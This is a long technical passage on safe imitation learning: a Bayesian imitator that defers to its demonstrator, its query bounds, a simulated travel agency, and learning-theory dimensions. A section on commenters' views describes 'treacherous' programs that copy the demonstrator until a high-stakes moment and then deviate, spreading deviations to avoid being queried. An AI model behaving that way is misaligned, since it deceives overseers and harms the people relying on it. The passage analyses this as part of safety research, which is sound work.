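Letting the finished rule abstain also avoids wasting questions on inputs where the answer is nearly a coin flip. Zhu's dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), which builds on work with Robert Nowak, studies this for inputs from a fixed distribution. The learner asks for labels during training, then produces a rule that can answer "yes" or "no" or abstain. An error has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss slightly below one half, such as 0.4. The benchmark is the best rule in the class that always answers.

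On a message where Ruth is split 55–45, even the best answer is wrong 45 per cent of the time, so abstaining does better than the benchmark. The learner can stop asking about such messages once her answers show that she is nearly undecided, even if they don't show which way she leans. An ordinary active learner may use most of its questions on these messages, which Zhu calls noise-seeking.

As a result, the number of labels grows only with powers of the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is how much worse than the benchmark the rule may be. Without abstention, and without assumptions that rule out noisy labels near the boundary, the number can grow like 1/ε². At that rate, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many labels, while the logarithm of 1/ε rises only from 4.6 to 6.9. Zhu's algorithm is also computationally efficient when a good regression method is available, and he extends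 the approach to neural networks. The algorithm assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, which limits its use for an assistant whose replies change the messages it receives.

Ruth still has to answer every message the rule abstains on, even after the training questions end. The saving in labels also depends on comparing the learner with a rule that always answers. Suppose Ruth considers a wrong reply about a contract a hundred times as bad as an abstention, and she wants the assistant to do as well as the best rule that may abstain. That rule answers only when she is at least 99 per cent likely to agree. The assistant then needs many labels to tell 98 per cent from 99 per cent, and the hard messages are the ones where she is almost sure rather than undecided.

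## Weigh the candidate policies by a prior: the Bayesian imitator and its query bound

The learners described so far start by treating all their rules equally. A Bayesian learner gives each rule a *prior weight*, the probability it assigns to that rule before seeing any data. Ruth's assistant could, for instance, give simple habits more weight than complicated ones. Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses such weights to decide what to do and when to leave the action to the demonstrator.

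### Acting only as far as the leading policies agree

Each candidate policy gives every action a probability, so it can describe a demonstrator who accepts a kind of invitation on some days and declines it on others. Whenever Ruth writes a reply herself, the assistant multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave her reply, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 to get the *posterior weights*. The assistant's own replies don't change the weights, because they contain no information about Ruth.

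The assistant then ranks the policies by posterior weight and keeps a *top set*. A policy is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and the set never holds more than 1/α policies. Suppose α is 0.05 and an invitation arrives about which four policies differ:

| Policy | Posterior weight | Chance of accepting | Chance of declining |
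|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

Policy D has only 1 per cent of the combined weight, so it is not in the top set. For each action, the assistant uses the lowest probability that any of the other three policies assigns to that action. It therefore accepts with probability 0.5, declines with probability 0.1, and defers to Ruth with the remaining probability of 0.4.

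If Ruth's true policy is in the top set, the assistant on its own never takes an action more often than she would. If her policy is A, she declines 10 per cent of the time, but an ordinary Bayesian learner, which averages all four policies, would decline 17.5 per cent of the time. The minimum rule also gives probability zero to any action she never takes. A limit on the size of the error would not guarantee this.

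The match isn't exact, because Ruth sometimes declines when the assistant defers. If her policy is A, the total chance of declining is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. In general, if the assistant defers with probability θ, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as under Ruth's own policy.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let *w* be the prior weight of Ruth's true policy. It stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least

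1 − α/*w*.

The proof uses the inverse of the true policy's posterior weight. This starts at 1/*w*, and its expected value never rises as Ruth's answers come in. A positive quantity with that property reaches 1/α with probability at most α/*w*. Until it does, the true policy has a weight of at least α and is in the top set. So α has to be well below *w*. If *w* is one in a million, an α of one in a hundred million keeps the true policy in the top set with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

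The theorem on questions limits the sum of the *cubes* of the deferral probabilities over an unlimited run. With |*A*| possible actions, the expected sum is at most

|*A*| · (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

The bound comes from the weighted average of the best *n* policies. The average's squared prediction errors add up to at most 6/*w* + 3 over the whole run. Adding one more policy can't change the average much, and since that policy has at least a share α of the weight, its own predictions must be close to Ruth's. Converting from the average to a single policy introduces a factor of 1/α², and allowing for up to 1/α policies introduces another 1/α. This limits disagreement on messages that Ruth answers. She answers with probability θ, so a bound on θ² becomes a bound on θ³.

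The assistant can keep asking questions forever even if the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. If it asks about message number *t* with probability 1/√*t*, the cubes sum to about 2.6, but it asks about 2,000 questions in the first million messages. Over any run of *t* messages, the expected number of questions is at most *t*^(2/3) times the cube root of the limit above on the sum of cubes. The share of messages it asks about therefore falls toward zero, but it falls much faster for a KWIK learner, which asks at most a fixed number of questions.

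As long as the true policy is in the top set, the gaps between the assistant's own action probabilities and Ruth's add up to exactly θ (0.4 in the example, if her policy is A). So the assistant's behaviour converges to hers as fast as its questions become rare.

The last theorem limits how much more likely a sequence of events can become when the assistant takes over from Ruth. Each step can multiply an event's probability by at most 1 + θ. If the deferral probabilities add up to 10, the factor is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion disaster becomes at worst a one-in-45,000 disaster. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this calculation, because it limits the number of questions only on average. The rare histories that end in disaster might contain many more. Under the theorem, Ruth's probability of an event has to fall enormously to lower the bound on the assistant's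 probability by a constant factor. But an event that has probability zero under her policy still has probability zero under the assistant, unless the true policy leaves the top set.

This kind of guarantee does not require a limit on how bad an event can be. Measured by regret, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is much like a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues consider the second rise far worse, since people may have excellent reasons for keeping an event so rare.

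All of these results assume that Ruth's policy is in the class. The theorem on events also assumes that neither she nor her clients react to who wrote a reply. A client who can tell that a program wrote to him may behave differently even if the words are the same.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a made-up travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she sends a colleague four yes-or-no requirements: whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each client and requirement, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are twelve probabilities, so the class has 3¹² = 531,441 policies. A client quits once the recommendations he gets are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under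 his own.

The simulation ran for 32,768 steps, and a request arrived in three steps out of eight on average, or about 12,300 requests in all. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries over 20 runs, about 4 per cent of the number of requests, and no client quit.

The imitator is extremely cautious at this setting. After 1,000 steps of one run, the policies in its top set assigned probabilities between 1/9 and 4/9 to a particular recommendation for the second client, so the imitator used the lowest of these, 1/9. One of the policies it consulted had a posterior weight of about one in 15 trillion.

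A short calculation roughly explains the number of questions. To tell a probability of 2/3 from one of 1/3, the imitator compares how well each fits the employee's answers. Each answer doubles or halves the ratio, and on average adds a third of a doubling in favour of the truth. A ratio of 10¹⁴ takes about 46.5 doublings, or 140 answers. Three clients therefore take 420 answers, and somewhat more because the imitator has to wait until the slowest of each client's requirements is met. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form for independent observations, in which the logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's weight and a rival's grows steadily, at a rate that measures how different their predictions are.

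For the same run, the theorem limits the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which allows 6 × 10¹⁹ questions in 32,768 steps. It guarantees less than one question per step only after about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. The theorem on unlikely events is equally impractical here. It limits an event's probability to less than 1 only if the employee herself would have caused the event with a probability of at most about 10^(−2.7 × 10¹⁹).

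Reducing α to 10⁻²⁸ would roughly double the number of answers the imitator needs, but it would raise the theorem's limit by a factor of 10⁴². The simulation therefore suggests that the imitator can do far better than its bound. However, the simulation is an easy case, because requests arrive at random, the employee's policy is in the class by construction, and almost every answer helps to separate the true policy from the other candidates. Ruth's mail may have none of these properties.

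### A case that forces 1/*w* questions

Part of the bound may be loose. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the cube of 1/α is necessary. They say that together with 1/*w* it makes the bound depend on the fourth power of 1/*w*, since α has to be smaller than *w*. But some classes do require about 1/*w* questions.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result, a reader described such a case, with *N* equally weighted policies and *N* important decisions. On each decision, a different policy disagrees with all the others. On one of them, the policy that disagrees is the true one, and following the majority would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask about nearly all of them. A co-author of the paper agreed that the number of questions could not be lower in general, and added that the paper's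 bound was worse.

These policies are the singletons from Ruth's reference codes. Suppose the codes have four binary digits, so there are 16, and each arrives once. Ruth wants only one event, and the assistant gives all 16 rules the same weight. With α at 0.01, every surviving rule stays in the top set. Since the rules are certain about their answers, the minimum rule gives both answers probability zero whenever two rules disagree, and the assistant behaves like KWIK enumeration. If Ruth's code is the *j*-th to arrive, it asks *j* questions, except that it never needs more than 15. If her code is equally likely to be in any position, the average is

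(1 + 2 + … + 15 + 15) / 16 = 8.44.

A different Bayesian learner could act whenever its posterior weights put the probability that it is wrong under 0.1. The first code is Ruth's with probability 1/16, or about 0.06, so the learner declines without asking. It gets no label, so its weights stay the same and it declines the other 15 codes as well. The third row of the table shows the same learner when Ruth reads every reply and corrects it. It then declines the first six codes and asks from the seventh on, because at most ten rules are left and the chance of an error is at least 0.1.

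| Learner | Most questions | Average questions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks unless all surviving rules agree | 15 | 8.44 | 0 |
| Acts if its error probability is under 0.1, and sees a label only if it asks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but sees every label | 9 | 3.38 | 1 at most, 0.38 on average |

If codes arrive more than once, the second learner declines Ruth's event every time. It estimates that each of these replies has a 6 per cent chance of being wrong, and nothing it sees can change that estimate.

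With 16 codes, asking about everything is better if one error is as bad as 100 questions. With 20-digit codes, the cautious learner still asks roughly 524,000 questions on average, because averaging over the possible positions of Ruth's code only halves the worst case. Most of the saving comes from acting despite some probability of error.

### Averaging over the prior

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds for each fixed demonstrator, however unusual, as long as the prior gives her policy some weight. An alternative would be a guarantee that holds on average over demonstrators drawn from the prior.

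Averaging over the prior doesn't help when the bound is proportional to 1/*w*. Each policy with weight *w* adds *w* × 1/*w* = 1 to the average of 1/*w*, so that average equals the number of policies, which is 16 for the codes, 531,441 for the travel agency and infinite for an infinite class.

A bound proportional to log(1/*w*) instead has an average proportional to the *entropy* of the prior, which measures how uncertain the learner is at the start. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 4 bits for the 16 codes and about 19 bits for the travel agency. The entropy can be finite even when the class is infinite. For example, if the first policy has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the average of 1/*w* is infinite but the entropy is 2 bits.

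According to Cohen and colleagues, the usual error bounds grow with log(1/*w*) for a Bayesian learner that averages all its policies, and with 1/*w* for one that follows its single most likely policy. Their imitator resembles the second in theory, because a policy barely inside the top set can cause a question just as the leading policy can. Many unlikely policies can therefore each cause a separate question.

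Entropy can also limit the number of questions if the learner tolerates errors. Suppose Ruth always follows one fixed rule, and the assistant asks only when its probability of error is at least 0.1. Each yes-or-no answer reduces its uncertainty by at least 0.47 bits on average. The total reduction can't exceed the entropy of the prior, so the assistant asks at most 2.1 times the entropy on average. For 20-digit codes with equal weights, this is about 43 questions instead of 524,000. But the calculation doesn't limit the number of errors, because the assistant may be wrong on nearly 10 per cent of the messages it answers. It also assumes that the choice of messages gives the assistant no information about Ruth's rule beyond her answers, which would be false if an adversary used her rule to pick the messages.

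Dividing a bound on the average number of errors by a policy's weight *w* gives a bound for a fixed demonstrator who follows that policy. This works because the policy contributes *w* times its own number of errors to the average. In the third row of the table, an average of 0.375 errors guarantees at most 6 for any particular code. The true maximum is 1, and for a policy with a weight of one in a million the bound would be too loose to be useful.

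### What a good prior buys, and what a bad one costs

A good prior lets the designer use a larger α, which removes more unlikely policies from the top set. The larger α makes the bound much smaller, but it is still large even with a very good prior. Suppose Ruth's policy has a prior weight of one half, she has two possible replies, and α is 0.005. The limit on the sum of cubes is then 960 million, so the theorem guarantees fewer questions than messages only after almost a billion messages.

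Cohen and colleagues suggest improving the prior by having the demonstrator answer everything for a while. If half the policies confidently predict that Ruth will accept an invitation and half that she will decline, her answer nearly doubles the weight of the true policy. Twenty such answers would raise a weight of one in a million to nearly 1. If only one policy disagrees with the rest each time, as with the codes, an answer raises the weight only from 1/*N* to 1/(*N* − 1), and the training period improves the prior very little.

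An α that is too large is more dangerous than one that is too small. Suppose the designer estimates *w* at one in a million and sets α to one in a hundred million, but the true *w* is one in ten billion. Then α/*w* is 100 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Ruth's policy may not be in the top set, and if the policies in the set agree, the assistant acts without asking. In the example with four policies, if Ruth's is D, the assistant accepts half of the invitations that she would always decline. An α that is too small usually leads to extra questions, and in the travel agency their number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

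Commenters on the announcement discuss one way a prior can be bad. A class that contains all programs of some kind includes programs that copy the demonstrator faithfully until a moment when a wrong action would matter most, and then deviate, which the commenters call *treacherous*. If the prior halves a program's weight with every extra bit of length, the danger depends on whether the shortest treacherous programs are shorter than an honest model of the demonstrator.

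One commenter sketched a learner for demonstrators who follow fixed yes-or-no rules. It assumes that the true rule has a weight of at least *w*, and that all the dangerous rules together have a weight of at most *b*. If the surviving rules for one answer outweigh those for the other by more than *b*, the dangerous rules can't have tipped the balance, and the learner gives that answer. It also answers if all the surviving rules agree. Otherwise it asks. At first each question removes about half of the surviving weight, and once the total is close to *b*, each question removes at least one rule of weight *w* or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly

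log(1/*b*) + *b*/*w*.

With a million equally weighted rules, a thousand of them dangerous, this gives on the order of a thousand questions, compared with nearly a million when the rules must be unanimous. The sketch assumes that whatever the safe rules favour is safe, even when it isn't what Ruth would do.

The commenters disagreed about how large *b*/*w* is likely to be. One argued that if models have a trillion bits, an honest one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. That would make the ratio 2¹⁰⁰, and no one could answer that many questions. The paper's author expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous program has to work out the right answer and also decide when to deviate from it. The other side replied that a short program can generate a longer one, so a part of a program can be more complicated than the whole. Neither side had evidence from real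 models.

The number of questions also depends on when the treacherous programs deviate, because one answer from the demonstrator removes every program that deviates at that moment. The author expected many of them to deviate at the same few important moments. The other commenter replied that capable programs would spread out their deviations, because a moment when the learner is likely to ask is a poor one to choose.

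### Which kind of bound to rely on

A guarantee averaged over the prior could suit a company that provides assistants to 10,000 people, if the prior matches how common each kind of policy is among its customers. The company can check this by testing whether policies with a combined prior weight of 1 per cent describe about 100 customers. If the prior is accurate, a learner that acts only when its error probability is under 0.1 will be wrong on fewer than 10 per cent of the replies it sends across all customers. Customers with unusual habits will receive more than their share of the errors.

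Ruth has only one assistant and one set of habits. If those habits are rare, a good average over other people doesn't protect her, so she has reason to prefer a guarantee for each fixed demonstrator. She has the same reason if the danger comes from treacherous programs, because their deviations are timed for the messages where an error does the most harm. Averages are also a poor guide when errors repeat unnoticed, as with the codes.

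An experimenter could measure how the number of questions grows by training the imitator on real correspondence with larger and larger classes. This would help to decide whether the fixed-demonstrator guarantee is practical. If the number grows like log(1/*w*), as the travel agency case suggests, Ruth could have the stronger guarantee with a few hundred answers. If it grows like 1/*w*, she would have to accept some errors or a smaller class. The simulation had only one class, so it can't show which growth rate is right.

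### Later work on the rate and on realizability

Several later papers build on the imitator or replace its assumptions, but none described here improves its bound on questions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) still reports the bound on the sum of cubes. It uses the imitator as a reference policy for a program that learns from rewards and is penalized for straying from the reference. For a small enough α, the penalty is at least as strong as it would be with the demonstrator's own policy as the reference, because the imitator's probabilities stay below hers.

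Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to harm. They look for the highest probability of harm under a theory that is both plausible and cautious, rather than the lowest probability that a plausible policy gives an action, and reject the action if the probability of harm is too high. Their bounds still need the true theory to have some prior weight. For independent observations, they note that if the truth is not in the class, the weights concentrate on the theories closest to it. A guarantee for the closest theory may not hold for the truth, and an imitator's observations are not independent.

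*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses no prior. It assumes that the mentor's behavior in one state is a guide to similar states, and a less reliable one the more the states differ. Both the number of questions and the regret grow more slowly than the number of steps *T*, even if some errors are irreversible. If each state is a point in *n* dimensions, the regret bound grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million messages is 100,000 with two features and 534,000 with ten. Ruth's messages surely have more than ten relevant features. The paper also describes a 2019 Bayesian result by Kosoy that bounds the regret on rewards for a finite number of hypotheses and states.

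Goel and colleagues come closest to removing the dependence on 1/*w*, for a learner that stops instead of asking. It sees complete threads from an old environment, but from a new one it sees only the situations the demonstrator met, not her actions. It stops when a few policies, called its *validators*, disagree. For demonstrators who follow fixed rules, it needs a number of threads that grows with log |Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of policies and ε is the permitted regret and stopping rate. For a million policies and an ε of 0.1, that is about 1,400 threads, ignoring constants and assuming the total cost of a thread is small.

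The argument for the validators starts with the case where an opponent draws the demonstrator's policy from a prior and the learner draws *K* validators from the same prior. Each of the *K* + 1 policies is then equally likely to be the first to disagree with the one in use, so the demonstrator's is strictly first with probability at most 1/(*K* + 1). With 99 validators, this bound is 1 per cent. A theorem about two-player games then shows that the learner can choose validators at random in a way that works against every policy in the class, without knowing the opponent's prior and without a factor of 1/*w*.

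The learner can do this because it sees in advance which situations the demonstrator meets in the new environment, and because it only has to stop in time on most threads. Ruth's assistant would need a record of the messages she received in the new setting, but not of her replies. Goel and colleagues also relax realizability. Their learner penalizes policies for disagreeing with the data instead of discarding them, and the guarantee weakens gradually the further the best policy in the class is from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues say only that their imitator would plausibly behave similarly, and whether it does is still an open question.

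## How many questions a hypothesis class can force

A hypothesis class that can describe a person must be enormous, so it matters whether the number of questions grows with the number of rules in the class or only with its logarithm. That depends on the structure of the class, which theorists describe with several quantities called dimensions. Each dimension measures how long an adversary can keep a learner in doubt.

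### The Littlestone dimension

For a learner that must always answer, the measure is the *Littlestone dimension*. An adversary draws a tree with an input at each branching point and two branches below it, one for "yes" and one for "no". All paths down the tree must have the same length, and for each path, some rule in the class must give exactly the answers along it. Whatever the learner answers, the adversary takes the other branch, and some rule still agrees with everything Ruth has supposedly said. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree.

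For Ruth's eight cut-offs, the tree starts with an invitation at four days' notice, continues with two or six days, and has a depth of three. For the 20-digit reference codes, the dimension is only one, because a single "yes" identifies Ruth's event and settles the answer for every other code. Littlestone showed that a learner can avoid making more errors than the dimension. It chooses the answer that would leave the set of rules with the larger Littlestone dimension, so every error reduces the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one.

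### The extended dimension, with four cut-offs

When the learner may also abstain, Zhang and Chaudhuri use a tree in which each branching point has three edges. Two solid edges, one to each branch, represent errors, and one dashed edge leads to the branch that the adversary takes if the learner abstains. Paths no longer need to be the same length. The *extended Littlestone dimension* of a class *H* with an error budget *k*, written E(*H*, *k*), is the largest *m* for which the adversary can draw a tree where every path with at most *k* solid edges has at least *m* edges in all.

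Their example has four cut-off rules, which in Ruth's case would set the cut-off at one, two, three or four days. The adversary's first invitation gives one day's notice. If the assistant abstains, the label is "no", which eliminates only one rule. The next two invitations, with two and three days' notice, work the same way. An assistant that is allowed no mistakes has to abstain all three times, so E(*H*, 0) is 3.

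If the assistant may err once, this tree is a poor choice for the adversary. The assistant can decline the first invitation, and the adversary can only make that an error by saying "yes", which reveals the cut-off and ends the game after one round. A balanced tree works better. The adversary first sends an invitation with two days' notice. Either label leaves two possible rules, and the next invitation distinguishes them. Every path has two edges, so E(*H*, 1) is 2.

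For a finite class, the dimension follows from a recursion. Let *H*(*x*, *y*) be the rules in *H* that answer *y* to the input *x*. The dimension of a single rule is 0. For a larger class, it is

E(*H*, 0) = 1 + max E(*H*(*x*, *y*), 0)

E(*H*, *k*) = 1 + max min{ E(*H*(*x*, *y*), *k* − 1), E(*H*(*x*, not *y*), *k*) } for *k* ≥ 1,

where each maximum runs over the inputs *x* on which the rules disagree and over both labels *y*. The minimum reflects the learner's choice between risking an error and abstaining.

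Zhang and Chaudhuri proved that a deterministic learner can make at most *k* errors while keeping the total of errors and abstentions to at most E(*H*, *k*), and that no such learner can guarantee a lower total. When *k* = 0, this is KWIK learning with exact yes-or-no labels. Li and colleagues had catalogued KWIK-learnable classes one at a time, but E(*H*, 0) gives the best possible number of questions for any class with such labels.

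Allowing one more error can eliminate the need to abstain. If Ruth wants up to three events from an unlimited supply of reference codes, a learner allowed two errors can be forced to abstain without limit, but one allowed three never needs to abstain.

### The eluder dimension and the star number

Russo and Van Roy introduced the *eluder dimension* in 2013 to analyze learners that choose actions with uncertain rewards. For yes-or-no rules, it is the length of the longest ordered list of inputs where, for each input, some rule in the class agrees with Ruth's on all the earlier inputs but disagrees with hers on that one. The maximum is over all the rules that Ruth might have.

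At a budget of zero, the recursion builds this kind of list, because it adds disputed inputs one at a time until only one rule is left. The eluder dimension therefore equals E(*H*, 0), the number of questions an adversary can force on a deterministic KWIK learner.

The *star number*, which Hanneke and Yang introduced in 2015, has a stricter condition. Each input must still be in doubt when the learner knows the labels of all the *other* inputs on the list, including the later ones. If Ruth's cut-off is five days, invitations with four and five days' notice meet this condition, because a cut-off of four would change only her answer to the four-day invitation and a cut-off of six only her answer to the five-day one. No third invitation can be added, so the star number of a class of cut-offs is 2. Cut-offs are hard for a KWIK learner because of the order in which the inputs arrive.

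The table compares three classes that each have 2²⁰ rules. Under a *parity* rule, Ruth has a secret list drawn from 20 features and accepts a message if it has an even number of the listed features.

| Class | Littlestone dimension | Star number | Eluder dimension (questions with no errors) | Errors and questions together, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity rules | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
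| Cut-offs | 20 | 2 | 1,048,575 | 1,447 |
| Reference codes | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

Parity rules are easy to learn without errors because the assistant can compute any answer that follows from earlier ones, as the route-finding program did with its edge costs. At most 20 messages can have answers that it can't compute this way.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proved that codes and cut-offs are, in a sense, the only two ways for a yes-or-no class to be hard. A very long eluder list always contains a long list on which the rules act like either reference codes or cut-offs. But the guaranteed length is only logarithmic in the length of the eluder list, so a class with an eluder dimension of a million might have no such list longer than about ten.

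### Why rich classes are expensive

The table also shows the two extremes for classes of this size. Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, proved that for a class of |*H*| yes-or-no rules,

log₂ |*H*| ≤ eluder dimension ≤ |*H*| − 1.

The enumeration bound is the upper limit on the number of questions. For the lower limit, the adversary picks any input on which the surviving rules disagree and gives a label that at least half of them predict. Each round eliminates at most half the surviving rules, so the learner remains uncertain for at least log₂ |*H*| rounds.

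If a person's policy takes a billion bits to describe, and different descriptions give different rules, then an adversary can force at least a billion questions on a KWIK learner. At fifty messages a day, Ruth would need about 55,000 years to answer them, even in the most favourable case.

Hanneke also proved that every infinite class of yes-or-no rules has an infinite eluder dimension, so no deterministic learner can avoid all errors on such a class with a fixed limit on its questions. Cohen and colleagues' class of linear-time policies is infinite, but their bound depends on the prior weight of the demonstrator's policy, so it is not a single limit for the whole class.

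Hanneke's theorem assumes that each input has only finitely many possible answers. The hidden point in the plane from the KWIK section doesn't contradict the theorem, even though that class is infinite and three questions are enough, because the answers there are distances, which can take infinitely many values.

Allowing errors helps with some rich classes but not others. Hanneke showed that the star number multiplied by the Littlestone dimension is at least log₂ |*H*|. If log₂ |*H*| is a billion bits, one of the two must be at least 31,623, so either an adversary can force that many errors on a learner that always answers, or the class contains that many inputs that act like reference codes.

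### Linear rules and a single neuron

Hypotheses that give probabilities or scores need a version of the eluder dimension with a scale ε. For each input on the list, some hypothesis must differ from the true score by more than ε, while its squared differences from the true scores on all earlier inputs add up to at most ε². The SAGE bound on questions uses this version.

For linear functions of *d* features, the dimension is of order *d* log(1/ε). *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on games with very many players, restates Russo and Van Roy's explicit bound. With 20 features, weights and inputs of length at most 1, and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 674. Halving ε to 0.05 adds only about 130. For quadratic functions of 20 features, the corresponding bound is about 41,000.

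These bounds apply when the rule reports a score. If it reports only whether the weighted sum is positive, as a linear classifier does, the eluder dimension and the star number are both infinite, even with two features. However many points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the points act like reference codes.

Neural networks are much worse than linear functions, and one neuron is enough to show it. Li, Foster and colleagues considered a *ReLU* unit, which computes a weighted sum plus an offset and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. With inputs of length at most 1 and weights and offset of combined length at most *R*, the star number, and therefore the eluder dimension, is at least

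(*R* / 4ε)^(*d*/2).

With *R* = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 9,500 for 20 features and 8 × 10¹⁹ for 100 features. The bound for linear functions of 100 features is about 3,400.

The proof places reference codes inside the neuron. If the possible inputs are points on a sphere, then for any point there is a ReLU unit that outputs zero everywhere except on a small cap around that point, where its output rises to ε. In high dimensions, the sphere has room for exponentially many points that lie outside each other's caps, and learning that the output is zero at all but one of them reveals nothing about the last. If Ruth's policy might contain one such neuron, the assistant has to consider that she might make an exception for any one of exponentially many narrow kinds of message.

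Intermediate cases depend on how flat the function can become. If a logistic curve turns weighted sums between −5 and 5 into probabilities, it is about 38 times steeper in the middle than at the ends. The known upper bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of that ratio, which here is more than 1,400. Bakhtiari (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved that some growth of this kind is unavoidable when the dimension is measured over the whole class.

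Hanneke found that any large enough class of real-valued functions has a large eluder dimension. Size here means the *covering number*, the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within a given distance of one of them on every input. If covering a class to within 0.3 takes 2^1,000,000 functions, its eluder dimension at ε = 0.1 is more than 71,000.

### The price of low regret

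A learner with a regret guarantee may err occasionally, so the eluder dimension doesn't determine how many questions it must ask. Sekhari and colleagues give a lower bound based on a version of the star number. If *s* is that number and Ruth's margin is ζ, a learner that guarantees regret below a multiple of ζ*T*/*s* must ask at least on the order of *s*/ζ² questions for some demonstrator. The factor of 1/ζ² arises because a demonstrator who is only slightly more likely to say "yes" than "no" has to answer many times before her preference becomes clear.

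A class of √*T* hypotheses, where *T* is the number of messages, illustrates the limit. Any learner that asks fewer than √*T* questions has regret of at least √*T* for some demonstrator in the class. With a million messages, the class has 1,000 hypotheses, and a learner must either ask about 1,000 questions or risk a regret of about 1,000.

A version of the reference codes shows why. Ruth's mail contains 1,000 equally common kinds of message, and she may accept one kind and decline the rest. Over a million messages, each kind arrives about 1,000 times. If she does accept one kind and the assistant never asks about it, the assistant wrongly declines all of those messages. A thousand questions in a million messages is modest, but the number grows with the number of kinds. With 100,000 kinds, the assistant needs about 100,000 questions to be sure of avoiding the error. But each kind then arrives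 only about ten times, so skipping the questions leads to about ten errors.

### Whether the worst case applies to a person's messages

In the worst case, these guarantees seem useless for any class that could contain a person's policy. Programs form an infinite class, and even a small neural network has an eluder dimension so large that it could force more questions than anyone could answer. The simplest reason to expect fewer questions is that Ruth's clients are not adversaries. If the class consists of 2²⁰ cut-offs and the notices arrive in random order, the earlier argument about random invitations gives fewer than 28 questions on average over a million messages, compared with more than a million in the worst case.

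For inputs from a fixed distribution, the relevant quantity is the *disagreement coefficient*. For any *r*, the rules that differ from Ruth's on at most a fraction *r* of messages put some fraction of messages in doubt, meaning that at least one of those rules differs from hers there. The coefficient is the largest value, over all *r*, of the fraction in doubt divided by *r*. For cut-offs it is at most 2, because rules close to Ruth's disagree with hers only just above or just below her cut-off. For 20-digit codes that all arrive equally often, it is about 524,000, because every other rule differs from Ruth's on only two codes, but together they put every code in doubt.

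Sekhari and colleagues replace the eluder dimension with a version of this coefficient when inputs are random, and show that it is always smaller. This helps with cut-offs but not with neural networks in general, because the exponential limit for a single neuron applies to the star number, which doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The lower bound on the number of questions also holds for random inputs if their distribution is bad enough.

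Ruth's mail probably doesn't have such a distribution. If only 200 of the million codes ever arrive, an assistant that gets the exact answer to each question asks at most 200 questions, whatever its hypothesis class contains. Similarly, a neuron can make an exception for exponentially many narrow kinds of message, but most of these kinds may never occur. However, the distribution of her mail changes when the assistant's replies lead to new kinds of conversation.

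The bounds can also be very loose. For 20 linear features, a margin of 0.1 and a million messages, the SAGE bound is about 19 million questions, ignoring constants, compared with 2,000 for the least-squares learner described earlier. A large eluder dimension therefore makes the SAGE bound useless, but it shows that a learner needs that many questions only if the learner must never err.

Another reply is that pre-training shrinks the effective class. A network that has read millions of letters starts with useful features and a rough idea of how people answer invitations, so the assistant needs to consider only policies near that starting point. Bakhtiari's work gives this some mathematical support, because restricting the eluder dimension to a small neighbourhood of the best model moves the penalty for flat curves into a less important part of the regret bound. But that result covers regret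 in decision problems with a simple kind of model, and does not bound the number of questions a pre-trained network would need.

A designer could shrink the class by freezing the network and learning only a linear function of 20 of its features. That brings the eluder dimension down to the hundreds, but the guarantee then holds only if Ruth's policy is linear in those features. If it isn't, the assistant can make mistakes without asking. Giving distant policies a low weight instead would keep them in the class, so the worst-case bound would still count them.

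#### A test with real correspondence

An experimenter could measure the number of questions directly, using several years of someone's messages and replies. The network learns from the messages in the order they arrived. At each new message, the experimenter searches for a second version of the network that fits all the earlier replies equally well but answers the new message differently. If the search succeeds, the earlier replies don't determine the answer within the class, and a cautious learner would have to ask. The share of messages for which this happens estimates the rate of questions.

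Suppose the share is inversely proportional to the number of messages seen, falling from one in ten after 1,000 messages to one in a hundred after 10,000. Asking about every message at first and then at this rate would take about 1,000 questions over a million messages, compared with 100,000 if the share stayed at one in ten. Repeating the test with a linear function of frozen features, a partly retrained network and a fully retrained one would show how much the size of the class matters in practice.

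The search would need a limit on how far the second version may depart from the original. A very large network can often fit almost any set of labels, so without a limit nearly every message would seem in doubt. The penalty in Sekhari and colleagues' Cartpole experiments set such a limit. The experimenter would also need to compare the assistant's replies with the person's real ones on the messages the search treats as settled, since too tight a limit would hide cases where the assistant is wrong and make the number of questions look small.

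## When the demonstrator acts at random

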